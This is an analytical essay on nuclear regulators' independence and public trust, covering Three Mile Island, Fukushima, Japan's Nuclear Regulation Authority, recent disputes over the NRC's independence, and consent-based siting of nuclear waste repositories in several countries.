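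The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Larger reactors raised a question that the AEC could not answer with certainty, at a time when people were less willing to take officials at their word. Because the AEC was secretive, people kept discovering things it had not told them, and its dual mandate gave them an obvious reason why. They might have forgiven a regulator with no programme to defend for withholding a report, or such a regulator might have had less reason to withhold it.

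The AEC had lost the confidence of organised opponents, some of its own scientists, the appeals court and a good part of Congress, the groups that could stop a licence or rewrite its law. Among the wider public, a 1975 Harris poll found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent against. The poll measured acceptance of the technology, not of the AEC, but it hardly suggests a general revolt. The AEC's successor did not have the dual mandate, but Wellock finds that public support for nuclear power continued to erode through the rest of the decade, while opponents took their campaigns to state governments and the ballot.

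## Nuclear regulators after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975, it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and rules, but not its duty to promote nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They did not recognise the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

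### The Kemeny report

President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission reported that very little radiation had escaped, and projected 0.7 extra cancers among the two million people living within fifty miles. The worst health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, to which the NRC had contributed. Some NRC officials recommended an evacuation after misinterpreting a burst of radiation, and others spent the weekend wrongly fearing that hydrogen in the reactor was about to explode.

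The commission also found that the AEC's promotional attitude had survived the split. A serving NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It focused so much on issuing licences that it neglected the safety of plants that already had one. The inspector responsible for Three Mile Island had recently completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. The relief valve that stuck was not on the list of "safety-related" parts because a second valve behind it could block the same pipe, and the second valve was left off because the relief valve was in front of it.

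The NRC had also had a warning in September 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency cooling in much the same way, without serious harm. In its published account, the NRC called this a valve malfunction and left out what the operators did. In 1978 one of its inspectors tried for five months to get his colleagues to take the matter up. A week before the Three Mile Island accident, he went over their heads to two commissioners, who thought it deserved more study.

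The Kemeny commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. The NRC no longer had any duty to help the industry, but it had the same people doing the same work. The report is therefore strong evidence that ending a dual mandate is not enough to make a regulator independent. The commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter and Congress kept the five and gave the chairman more power.

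### Earning trust

The Three Mile Island accident began the period that Wellock calls "earning trust", when the industry aimed to win public confidence by running reactors well instead of telling people they were safe. In 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which confidentially inspects and grades its members' plants. The NRC stationed its own inspectors full time at every plant. Around 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they were capable of producing. Since the early 2000s the figure has been about 90 per cent, which is hard to achieve if plants often break down.

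A good record is weak evidence about rare disasters, as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant showed. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressurised water. A few months earlier, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the company wait until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that they had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. Nobody was hurt, so the plant's accident record gave no sign of the danger.

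According to Wellock (2017), Commissioner Kenneth Rogers proposed the NRC's Principles of Good Regulation in 1989, and the agency adopted them on 17 January 1991. The five principles are independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. In the slides *Principles of Good Regulation*, Wellock (2016) traces independence and openness to the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s, efficiency and clarity to the deregulation movement of the 1980s, and reliability to both.

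The NRC's *Principles of Good Regulation* defines independence in terms of ethics and professionalism. It adds that independence "does not imply isolation", because the agency must seek facts and opinions from companies and the public, then give explicit reasons for its decisions. The definition does not cover who may dismiss a commissioner. Wellock says critics have used the principles to hold the agency to its commitments. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) criticised the agency for leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly twenty years.

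Licensing hearings had long frustrated both the public and the companies, and openness did little to improve their reputation. Much of the frustration came from their trial-like format. A resident who simply didn't want a reactor nearby had to turn that objection into a specific technical dispute with the application. The companies had to respond to these disputes even though they suspected, often correctly, that the real objection was to the plant itself. Wellock told the National Academies workshop that people did not see the debates as a useful way to find out who was right. Opponents increasingly took their case to state and local governments instead.

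### Shoreham

The most expensive example was the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, east of New York City. The Long Island Lighting Company said in the mid-1960s that it would cost less than $100 million, but it eventually cost more than $5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new plants to have a workable emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles. Such a plan normally relied on local police and officials. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the county refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it assume that local officials would help in a real emergency, even if they had said they would not.

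In April 1989 the NRC approved a full-power licence for Shoreham. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. The plant never operated commercially, but the company's customers paid for most of it.

Neither the county nor the state had a legal veto, because federal law lets only the NRC judge a reactor's radiation safety. But a rule meant to protect residents had made their governments' cooperation necessary, and withholding it worked better than years of hearings had. The tactic failed at Seabrook, a reactor in New Hampshire just across the border from Massachusetts. Massachusetts refused to help plan for it, but the NRC licensed it in 1990 under the same revised rule. Shoreham's owner was in much worse financial trouble and had a governor to bargain with. Wellock says that most plants that were rejected or closed failed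 for economic reasons, so Shoreham is weaker evidence of the power of local opinion than it looks.

### Japan's regulator before 2011

Japan had a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating nuclear power and promoting it.

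In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the ministry that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had concealed damage. The regulators gave TEPCO his name and took two years to make the matter public.

NISA also interfered with public participation. In July 2011 Chubu Electric, another power company, disclosed that NISA had asked it to help fill a 2007 public meeting about using plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant. NISA had also asked it to have local people ask prepared questions, so that opponents would not dominate. Chubu said it had encouraged people to attend but had refused to plant the questions. An inquiry set up by the ministry found that officials had tried to influence several other meetings. This is manipulation, the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, although the meetings would have looked like ordinary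 consultations to observers.

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by parliament, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could knock out all its electricity, but NISA had not made TEPCO do anything about it. In an unusually literal case of regulatory capture, another official safety body had asked the power companies in the 1990s to write the justification for not planning for a long power cut.

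### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Parliament abolished NISA, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. Its design answered the inquiry's complaints one by one:

- **Independence.** Five commissioners serve fixed terms, and parliament must approve them. The authority comes under the environment ministry, which has no industry to promote.
- **Open meetings.** The commissioners debate in public, and the authority streams the meetings and publishes minutes.
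- **Staffing.** The government's guidelines excluded people who had recently worked for nuclear companies from the commission. Staff who came from the ministries that promote nuclear power may not go back to them, although the law allowed exceptions for the first five years.

Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has used its powers. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at Sendai because it had missed the deadline for building an anti-terrorism facility. In 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath it. But in 2023 the commissioners voted four to one to let reactors run for more than sixty years by not counting the time they had spent idle. NRA staff had already discussed the change privately with the industry ministry. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler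 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities, which averted a shutdown.

The hardest test for Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) came at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu Electric had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the NRA that it had generated twenty simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to their average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had first picked the one they wanted, then chosen nineteen others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) says workers had felt pressured by senior managers to manipulate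 the data.

The NRA had approved the shaking estimate in September 2023, as The Independent's *Japan's 'most dangerous' nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* notes, and learned of the fraud only from a whistleblower in February 2025. Its response was very different from its predecessor's handling of Sugaoka's letter. It investigated and stopped the review, and its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denounced the company at a public meeting. In September 2026 Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw the restart applications. An independent regulator still depends on the company for most of its data, but independence mattered here because it gave an employee somewhere to take the evidence.

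Japanese courts have lately relied heavily on this system of review. The Hiroshima High Court ordered the Ikata 3 reactor to stop in 2017 and again in 2020, but both orders were overturned on appeal. In February 2026 a court in Iwakuni rejected another petition against the reactor, from 162 residents, and called the company's view that there was no active fault nearby "not unreasonable", according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor*. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* reports that in July a Kyoto court rejected a suit by some 3,400 people to halt the Oi plant. A judge in Toyama reasoned that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting a reactor after experts had examined its safety, according to Kyodo's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. Relying on experts seems sensible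 for judges who aren't seismologists, but after Hamaoka it is reasonable to ask what the experts were given to examine.

Restarts also need the local governor's agreement, by custom rather than law. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had to wait for the governor of Niigata, who agreed in November 2025. In a prefectural survey that autumn, about 60 per cent of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70 per cent worried about TEPCO running the plant. The prefectural assembly had rejected a petition for a referendum. One reactor restarted in 2026, but TEPCO delayed a second after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). Progress has been slow across the country, with only 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors running in January 2026. The Associated Press's *Japan's nuclear watchdog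 halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026) described public opinion as divided.

### What the polls measured

The best-known polls from the United States and Japan measured opinion of nuclear power or of government in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people thought of the regulators.

| Poll | Question | Before the accident | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
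| CBS News, United States | Whether people approved of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986), 57% (2008) |
| Edelman, Japan | Whether people trusted the government to do what is right | 51% (late 2010) | 25% (late 2011) | |
| Asahi Shimbun, Japan | Whether people favoured restarting idle reactors | | | 27% (2018), 51% (2023) |

Edelman surveyed only well-educated and fairly well-off people. Among them, trust in Japanese energy companies fell even further, from 75 to 29 per cent.

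The recovery in American support by 2008 fits the idea that safe operation earns trust, and the low point in 1986 followed the Chernobyl disaster, for which the NRC was not responsible. But energy prices may also have affected support. Oil was very expensive in 2008, and Japanese support for restarting reactors rose above 50 per cent in 2023, after the war in Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices. People may accept a reactor because they need the electricity and still have a low opinion of the agency that licensed it.

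### Are trusted regulators too slow?

Critics argue that a regulator that worries about public confidence will delay everything, because the public blames it for accidents but not for plants that are never built. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney complains that the reforms proposed after Three Mile Island rearranged organisation charts without giving the NRC any reason to care about cheap electricity. Caution can also cause deaths. Weart told the National Academies workshop that radiation from Fukushima had killed nobody, but that the reactor shutdowns that followed worldwide had increased fossil fuel use and contributed to an estimated 30,000 premature deaths from air pollution.

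In a 2016 comparison of construction costs, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that the median cost of American reactors finished after Three Mile Island was nearly three times that of reactors finished before it. Companies had to redesign half-built plants. President Trump made the complaint official in May 2025 in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump also blamed the agency's hourly fees, which reward it for working slowly, and the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

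The number of new reactors built in the United States is a misleading measure of how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held back construction. The NRC licensed fourteen large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies built only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. Licensing Vogtle took about four years, while construction took more than a decade and the project cost over $30 billion. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed before Three Mile Island, from dozens a year in the early 1970s to two in 1978, and costs had been rising since the late 1960s. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but it was one cause among several.

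Public confidence also does not depend on all of this delay. Most of the order concerns staff reviews, fees and radiation limits, and one five-word line requires the NRC to streamline public hearings. An agency could speed up its engineering reviews and still publish its reasons and listen to objectors. Recent results suggest that reviews could be shortened. In her *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (EIN Presswire, 2026), Senator Shelley Moore Capito said that the NRC had just completed its fastest ever second renewal of a reactor licence, in nearly half the usual time and at nearly half the cost of two years earlier. At Shoreham, by contrast, the company got its licence but saved nothing, because the plant's neighbours would not accept it.

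### The dispute over the NRC's independence

Congress had already told the NRC in 2024, with support from both parties, to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Trump's order went further by making "facilitating nuclear power" part of the agency's mission, setting an eighteen-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and calling for American nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050. This gave the regulator a stake in the number of reactors, though it did not restore the AEC's dual mandate, since the NRC still does not build or fund them.

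In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029, by an email that gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and delay new reactors.

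The Supreme Court then removed most of the legal doubt on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Justice Sotomayor's dissent names the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials are accountable to the people only if the president, whom the people elect, can remove them. This is an argument from what Scharpf calls input legitimacy, and it has force because nobody votes for a nuclear commissioner. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and hardly any of them can tell whether he dismissed an official for incompetence or for refusing to approve an unsafe design.

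Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government and that independence from industry matters most. The distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate when the president has set a target for the industry's growth. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, insists that it does. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), he told a conference in March 2026 that independence does not mean isolation. The 1991 principles include a similar statement, but it concerns listening to companies and the public, whereas Nieh was talking about working with other federal agencies. He defined success as "shovels in the ground", although the Kemeny commission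 had criticised the NRC for putting licensing first.

Several safeguards have weakened since the order. The White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules. Nilsen describes an internal NRC plan that would cut inspection hours by 40 per cent, and those for emergency preparedness by 56 per cent. An NRC official defended the cuts by saying that these inspections rarely find much. That could be because the plants are well run, or partly because operators take more care when they expect inspectors. The agency has also lost many experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warns in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* that interns and fellows will replace them.

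The NRC's new rules for contested hearings, published on 3 November 2026, set strict deadlines, but the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers. The restriction would have hurt local groups most.

Two weeks later the NRC published a rule limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC had kept this panel's warning about Fermi 1 confidential in 1956. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the panel will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within ninety days. The NRC called the change non-controversial. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

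## Nuclear waste sites in the United States, Finland, Sweden and Canada

Spent fuel from a nuclear reactor stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries with a plan for it intend to seal it in metal canisters and bury it several hundred metres down in stable rock. One district would then permanently hold the waste from electricity that the whole country used.

Nuclear waste disposal poses much the same engineering problem everywhere, but governments have chosen sites in opposite ways. In 1987 the US Congress imposed a site on Nevada that still holds no waste. Finland and Sweden gave local councils a veto and found sites. The towns that agreed also differed from Nevada in other ways, such as already having reactors, so the veto, which advocates of consent credit, may not be the only reason they agreed.

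### How Congress chose Yucca Mountain

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Energy Department was to search fairly for a site by comparing candidates on their merits, studying three in detail and recommending one. It was also to look for a second site, so that no region had to take all the waste. In May 1986 the department shortlisted Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Hanford in Washington state and Deaf Smith County in Texas, although it had ranked Hanford last of five candidates in its own analysis. On the same day it suspended the second-site search, which had angered voters in the East and Midwest.

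In December 1987 Congress dropped the Texas and Washington sites, leaving only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only four members of Congress. The choice was defensible, since studying three sites would have cost billions and the department had ranked Yucca Mountain first. But a participant in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-295* called the decision a mistake and said Congress had bowed to public opposition as well as tight budgets.

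Nevada fought the project in the courts and refused to supply water for it. In 1991 the nuclear industry tried advertising. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1993 that about a third of the Nevadans who had seen the adverts said they had become less supportive, roughly twice as many as said they had become more supportive.

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a governor object to a site, but a simple majority in both houses of Congress could override the objection. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected to the Yucca Mountain site in April 2002. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him, and the Senate did the same in July. Nevada's veto therefore amounted to consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because the state could object but Congress made the final decision.

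Two events also weakened the government's scientific case. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the radiation standard for the site because it covered only the first 10,000 years, although the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest doses might come much later. In 2005 the Energy Department disclosed emails in which government scientists wrote about making up records for quality inspectors.

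The department applied to the NRC for a licence in 2008. By 2010, when Barack Obama was president and Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader, the department was trying to withdraw the application. It had spent nearly $15 billion. According to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*, government auditors found that the department had cited no technical or safety problem as a reason for stopping.

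A court made the NRC resume its review, and in 2015 the agency's staff concluded that the design met the safety requirements but that the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. That is some evidence that the site would have been safe, but it isn't conclusive, because the NRC has never held full hearings on nearly 300 objections from Nevada and others.

### The case for consent

After stopping work on Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration appointed a commission to find another approach. The Blue Ribbon Commission's *A Consent-Based Approach to Siting and Developing Future Facilities* (2012) blames the failure on rigged site selection, rigid deadlines, unreliable funding, changes of leadership and, above all, the opposition of most Nevadans and their leaders. It proposed that affected communities decide whether to accept a site, and that binding agreements set out what they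 would get and what they could still control.

The commission contrasted Yucca Mountain with the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme in a deep salt bed. Leaders in nearby Carlsbad had supported the project since the early 1970s, and it opened in 1999 after years of bargaining between the state and federal governments. In February 2014, after the commission had reported, a drum burst underground and released radioactivity. The plant stopped taking waste for about three years, but Carlsbad's leaders continued to support it.

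This comparison is suggestive, but the two projects handle different waste. It also oversimplifies local support. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has long wanted the licensing to go ahead. The state opposed the project, as did Las Vegas, about 100 miles away, and the Western Shoshone, who claim the mountain under an 1863 treaty. If the host's consent had been required, the result would have depended on who counted as the host.

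The commission took no position on Yucca Mountain. Four years later, a council of the Bipartisan Policy Center (2016) agreed with the commission that the programme needed an overhaul, but the council's members remained divided over whether to continue licensing the Nevada site.

### Finland: a council that could say no

Finland's power companies screened the whole country for sites between 1983 and 1985 instead of asking for volunteers. They made preliminary investigations until 1992 and then studied four sites in detail, all of which had suitable rock. The Blue Ribbon Commission reports that local support was strongest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, the two municipalities that already had reactors.

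Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the developer must first obtain a "decision-in-principle" that the project is good for society as a whole. The government asks the municipal council and the radiation regulator, STUK, for their views, and cannot approve the project if the council objects. If the council agrees and STUK sees no safety obstacle, the government may approve the project, and parliament then accepts or rejects that approval without amending it. The council has no veto over the later construction and operating licences, so it must commit itself before the detailed design is finished.

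Eurajoki at first opposed a repository, but in January 2000 its council voted for one by 20 to 7, and in May 2001 parliament ratified the government's approval by 159 to 3. The developer, Posiva, belongs to two power companies, whereas the regulator, STUK, comes under the health ministry. Eurajoki relied mainly on STUK for expert advice instead of hiring its own reviewers, so STUK's independence was especially important. Posiva had agreed to lease a manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly.

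Finland's government licensed construction of the repository in 2015, and at the end of 2021 Posiva applied to operate it. In 2026 Finland remained closer than any other country to burying its spent fuel, but it had missed its planned 2020 start.

### Sweden: two refusals, then a yes

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Swedish nuclear companies' waste organisation, now called SKB, drilled wherever the rock looked promising and the landowner agreed. Local people objected, and at Kynnefjäll, in the west, residents guarded a mountain around the clock for almost twenty years. SKB stopped the drilling programme in 1985, partly because the government asked it to.

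In 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wrote to every municipality in the country, inviting volunteers. Storuman and Malå, two thinly populated northern municipalities, agreed to let it study whether they might be suitable for a waste repository. Both then held referendums on whether to continue and voted no. SKB left and turned to places with nuclear facilities nearby. In 2001 the councils of Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both had reactors, agreed to test drilling, while neighbouring Tierp declined.

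SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 because the rock was better. The two finalist municipalities had already agreed to split local benefits worth about $300 million, with roughly 75 per cent going to the loser, because the winner would also gain jobs and construction. Neither council could treat the money as payment for taking the waste, since a municipality would receive more of it if it was not chosen.

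A Swedish municipal council keeps its veto until the government decides whether to approve the project. The law lets the government override a veto for a waste site of exceptional national importance, but not if a suitable site exists in another municipality that is likely to accept it. The Nuclear Waste Fund, which the reactor owners pay into, covered the municipalities' costs of following the project and hiring experts. Public money also supported environmental groups, which argued that the copper canisters might corrode faster than SKB expected.

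Because of that argument, an environmental court advised the government in January 2018 not to approve the repository until SKB had resolved the doubts about corrosion. The radiation regulator recommended approval, but SKB had to supply more evidence. Östhammar's council consented in October 2020, by 38 votes to 7, and the government approved the project in January 2022. Construction began in January 2025, and SKB expects to bury the first fuel in the 2030s. SKB thus had to answer to a regulator, a court and a council with different powers, and to critics who had enough money to review its files.

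### Canada: volunteers on treaty land

Canada's first plan to bury its nuclear waste failed before a site was chosen. In 1998 a review panel concluded that the plan was technically sound on balance but did not have the public's confidence. Parliament then required the companies that own the waste to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which spent three years asking Canadians what they valued before recommending a repository. At the National Academies workshop, the former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane praised Canada for consulting the public without presuming the conclusions. That fairly describes the early consultations, but since the government accepted the plan for a repository in 2007, the question has been where to put it.

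The search opened in 2010, and 22 communities joined by asking for information. The organisation then checked whether each area was obviously unsuitable, assessed its geology and economy, and drilled boreholes in the few places that stayed interested. Each community could leave at any time before signing a final agreement and chose how to show that it was willing. The organisation paid for the communities' independent experts. However, its promise not to impose a site was a policy, and no statute gave the communities a veto. The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, is a separate body and has not yet licensed the repository.

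By 2020 two areas remained, both in Ontario, each involving a town and a First Nation. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in the north-west of the province, between Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. The nation had voted to allow detailed site studies but said that the vote did not signify approval of the project. It will assess the project under its own process as well as the federal one. The organisation hopes to begin operating the site in the early 2040s.

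| Place | Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | 1995 | Residents | About 70% against further studies |
| Malå, Sweden | 1997 | Residents | 54% against further studies |
| Eurajoki, Finland | January 2000 | Council | 20 to 7 for the repository |
| Saugeen Ojibway Nation, Canada | January 2020 | Members | 1,058 to 170 against a separate repository for less radioactive waste |
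| Östhammar, Sweden | October 2020 | Council | 38 to 7 for the repository |
| Ignace, Canada | April and July 2024 | Residents, then council | 77% in favour, then unanimous |
| South Bruce, Canada | October 2024 | Residents | 51% in favour, but not chosen |

### The Swiss compensation survey

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested how an offer of compensation affects people's willingness to accept a local burden for the benefit of the whole country. In 1993 they surveyed 305 residents in and around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss mountain village of about 2,100 people that was a candidate for a repository for low- and medium-level waste. Asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8 per cent said yes, 44.9 per cent said no, and 4.3 per cent did not care.

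The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident. The annual payment was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person, depending on the group. Support fell to 24.6 per cent, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. When interviewers offered more to the people who refused, only one changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Someone may accept a burden because the country needs a site, yet refuse to sell their safety. There are other possible explanations:

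- **Risk.** A large offer might suggest that the site is more dangerous than officials have admitted. Only about 6 per cent of respondents said they saw such a link, though people may not know what influenced them.
- **Bargaining.** Some people might refuse in the hope of getting more. The failure of the higher offers counts against this, unless they expected the bidding to continue.
- **The order of the questions.** Everyone answered first without the money and then with it. Hearing a payment added to a question they had just answered might have felt like an attempted bribe. A separate group that heard only the paid version would have tested this.

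The village's voters later approved the repository, in 1994, after the developer had negotiated payments to the municipality, so the survey does not show that compensation always reduces consent. Residents may see a sum their community negotiates differently from a price an interviewer quotes to each of them. The Swedish agreement avoided the risk of payments reducing consent by giving more money to the municipality that was not chosen.

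Voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden blocked the repository at Wolfenschiessen by rejecting the plans in 1995 and again in 2002. The Swiss parliament then abolished the cantons' veto over nuclear waste sites.

### Do fair procedures make bad news acceptable?

Much of the argument for consent-based siting depends on people accepting an unwelcome decision if they think the procedure was fair. Swedish political scientists tested whether they do in twenty-seven experiments, most with secondary-school students. In some, participants read about a decision, such as whether local schools should ban religious symbols, and learned whether experts, politicians or a referendum had made it. In others, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to decide whether to give it to charity or spend it on a party. The researchers varied how each class decided.

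In an experiment, 312 adults rated their acceptance on a seven-point scale from complete refusal to complete acceptance. Holding a referendum instead of letting experts decide raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, or 10% of the scale's range. Getting the decision participants wanted raised it by about 2.4 points, or 40% of the range.

In the experiment closest to a regulator's public hearing, some classes discussed the options before an expert decided. Discussion made the procedure seem fairer, by 0.17, but raised acceptance of the decision by only 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.18. These findings fit the American experience with reactor hearings, which let residents speak but rarely led them to accept the plant.

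Procedure mattered most, relative to the result, when the researchers interfered by making students in some classes vote again after the first vote had gone against one option. Students' acceptance of the decision was 0.135 higher if nobody had interfered and 0.249 higher if they got the result they wanted. Nevadans had a similar complaint about Congress, which changed the rules in 1987 during the search for a waste site.

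The team then surveyed a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council had an effect of 0.02, while a favourable result had an effect of 0.42. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two other survey experiments, also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable if it was the one they wanted.

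In almost all of the Swedish experiments, participants also rated the procedure as fairer when they liked the result. A poll that asks residents whether a siting process is fair may therefore partly measure how many of them want the repository.

None of these decisions would last for centuries or put anyone's health at risk, and the researchers measured acceptance within minutes. Fair treatment over many years could still build trust in an agency. In repeated surveys of the same people about a large land-use decision, those who thought the process was fair were more willing to trust the authority and accept the result. But given the experiments, polite treatment alone is unlikely to persuade a town that doesn't want nuclear waste to accept it.

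A veto, unlike a hearing, can change the result. Storuman and Malå refused a repository, and SKB withdrew. On this view, the Swedish process succeeded mainly by finding a place where most people already agreed to a repository, and it converted relatively few opponents.

### Did the veto produce the consent?

High trust in government may have been necessary for the Nordic results, but it is not enough to explain them without the veto. Swedes and Finns generally trust public authorities more than Americans do. However, Sweden was also a high-trust country in the early 1980s, and its drilling programme still failed when SKB had not asked the municipalities first.

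The presence of reactors is a more serious rival explanation. Eurajoki, Östhammar and Oskarshamn all had them, whereas Storuman, Malå and Tierp, which withdrew, did not. In a reactor town, many families know people who work at the plant, and the spent fuel is already there, so refusing a repository would not remove it. After 1985, SKB started asking permission and also ended up in nuclear towns, and the Swedish case alone cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

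Other places suggest that familiarity with nuclear power is neither necessary nor sufficient for local support of a waste site. Carlsbad, Wolfenschiessen and Ignace had no reactors but supported hosting nuclear waste. South Bruce is a short drive from one of the largest nuclear plants in the world, and its residents split almost evenly on whether to host a site.

Jobs and money clearly attracted volunteers. Ignace has about 1,200 residents and has lost much of its mining and forestry work. Its agreement is worth about 170 million Canadian dollars over eighty years, or roughly 1,800 dollars per resident per year. But Storuman and Malå also needed jobs, and they voted no after hearing the case. Economic need seems to explain which towns enter talks better than it explains which towns finally agree.

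It also raises the question of whether consent from a poor community is free, especially for Indigenous peoples whose poverty has a lot to do with earlier government decisions. In the early 1990s a US federal negotiator approached many tribes about storing spent fuel. A band of the Goshute in Utah later agreed to host a private storage site. The NRC licensed it in 2006, but the band was divided and the state blocked the project. The Goshute were arguably both a poor people under pressure and a sovereign nation that a state had overruled.

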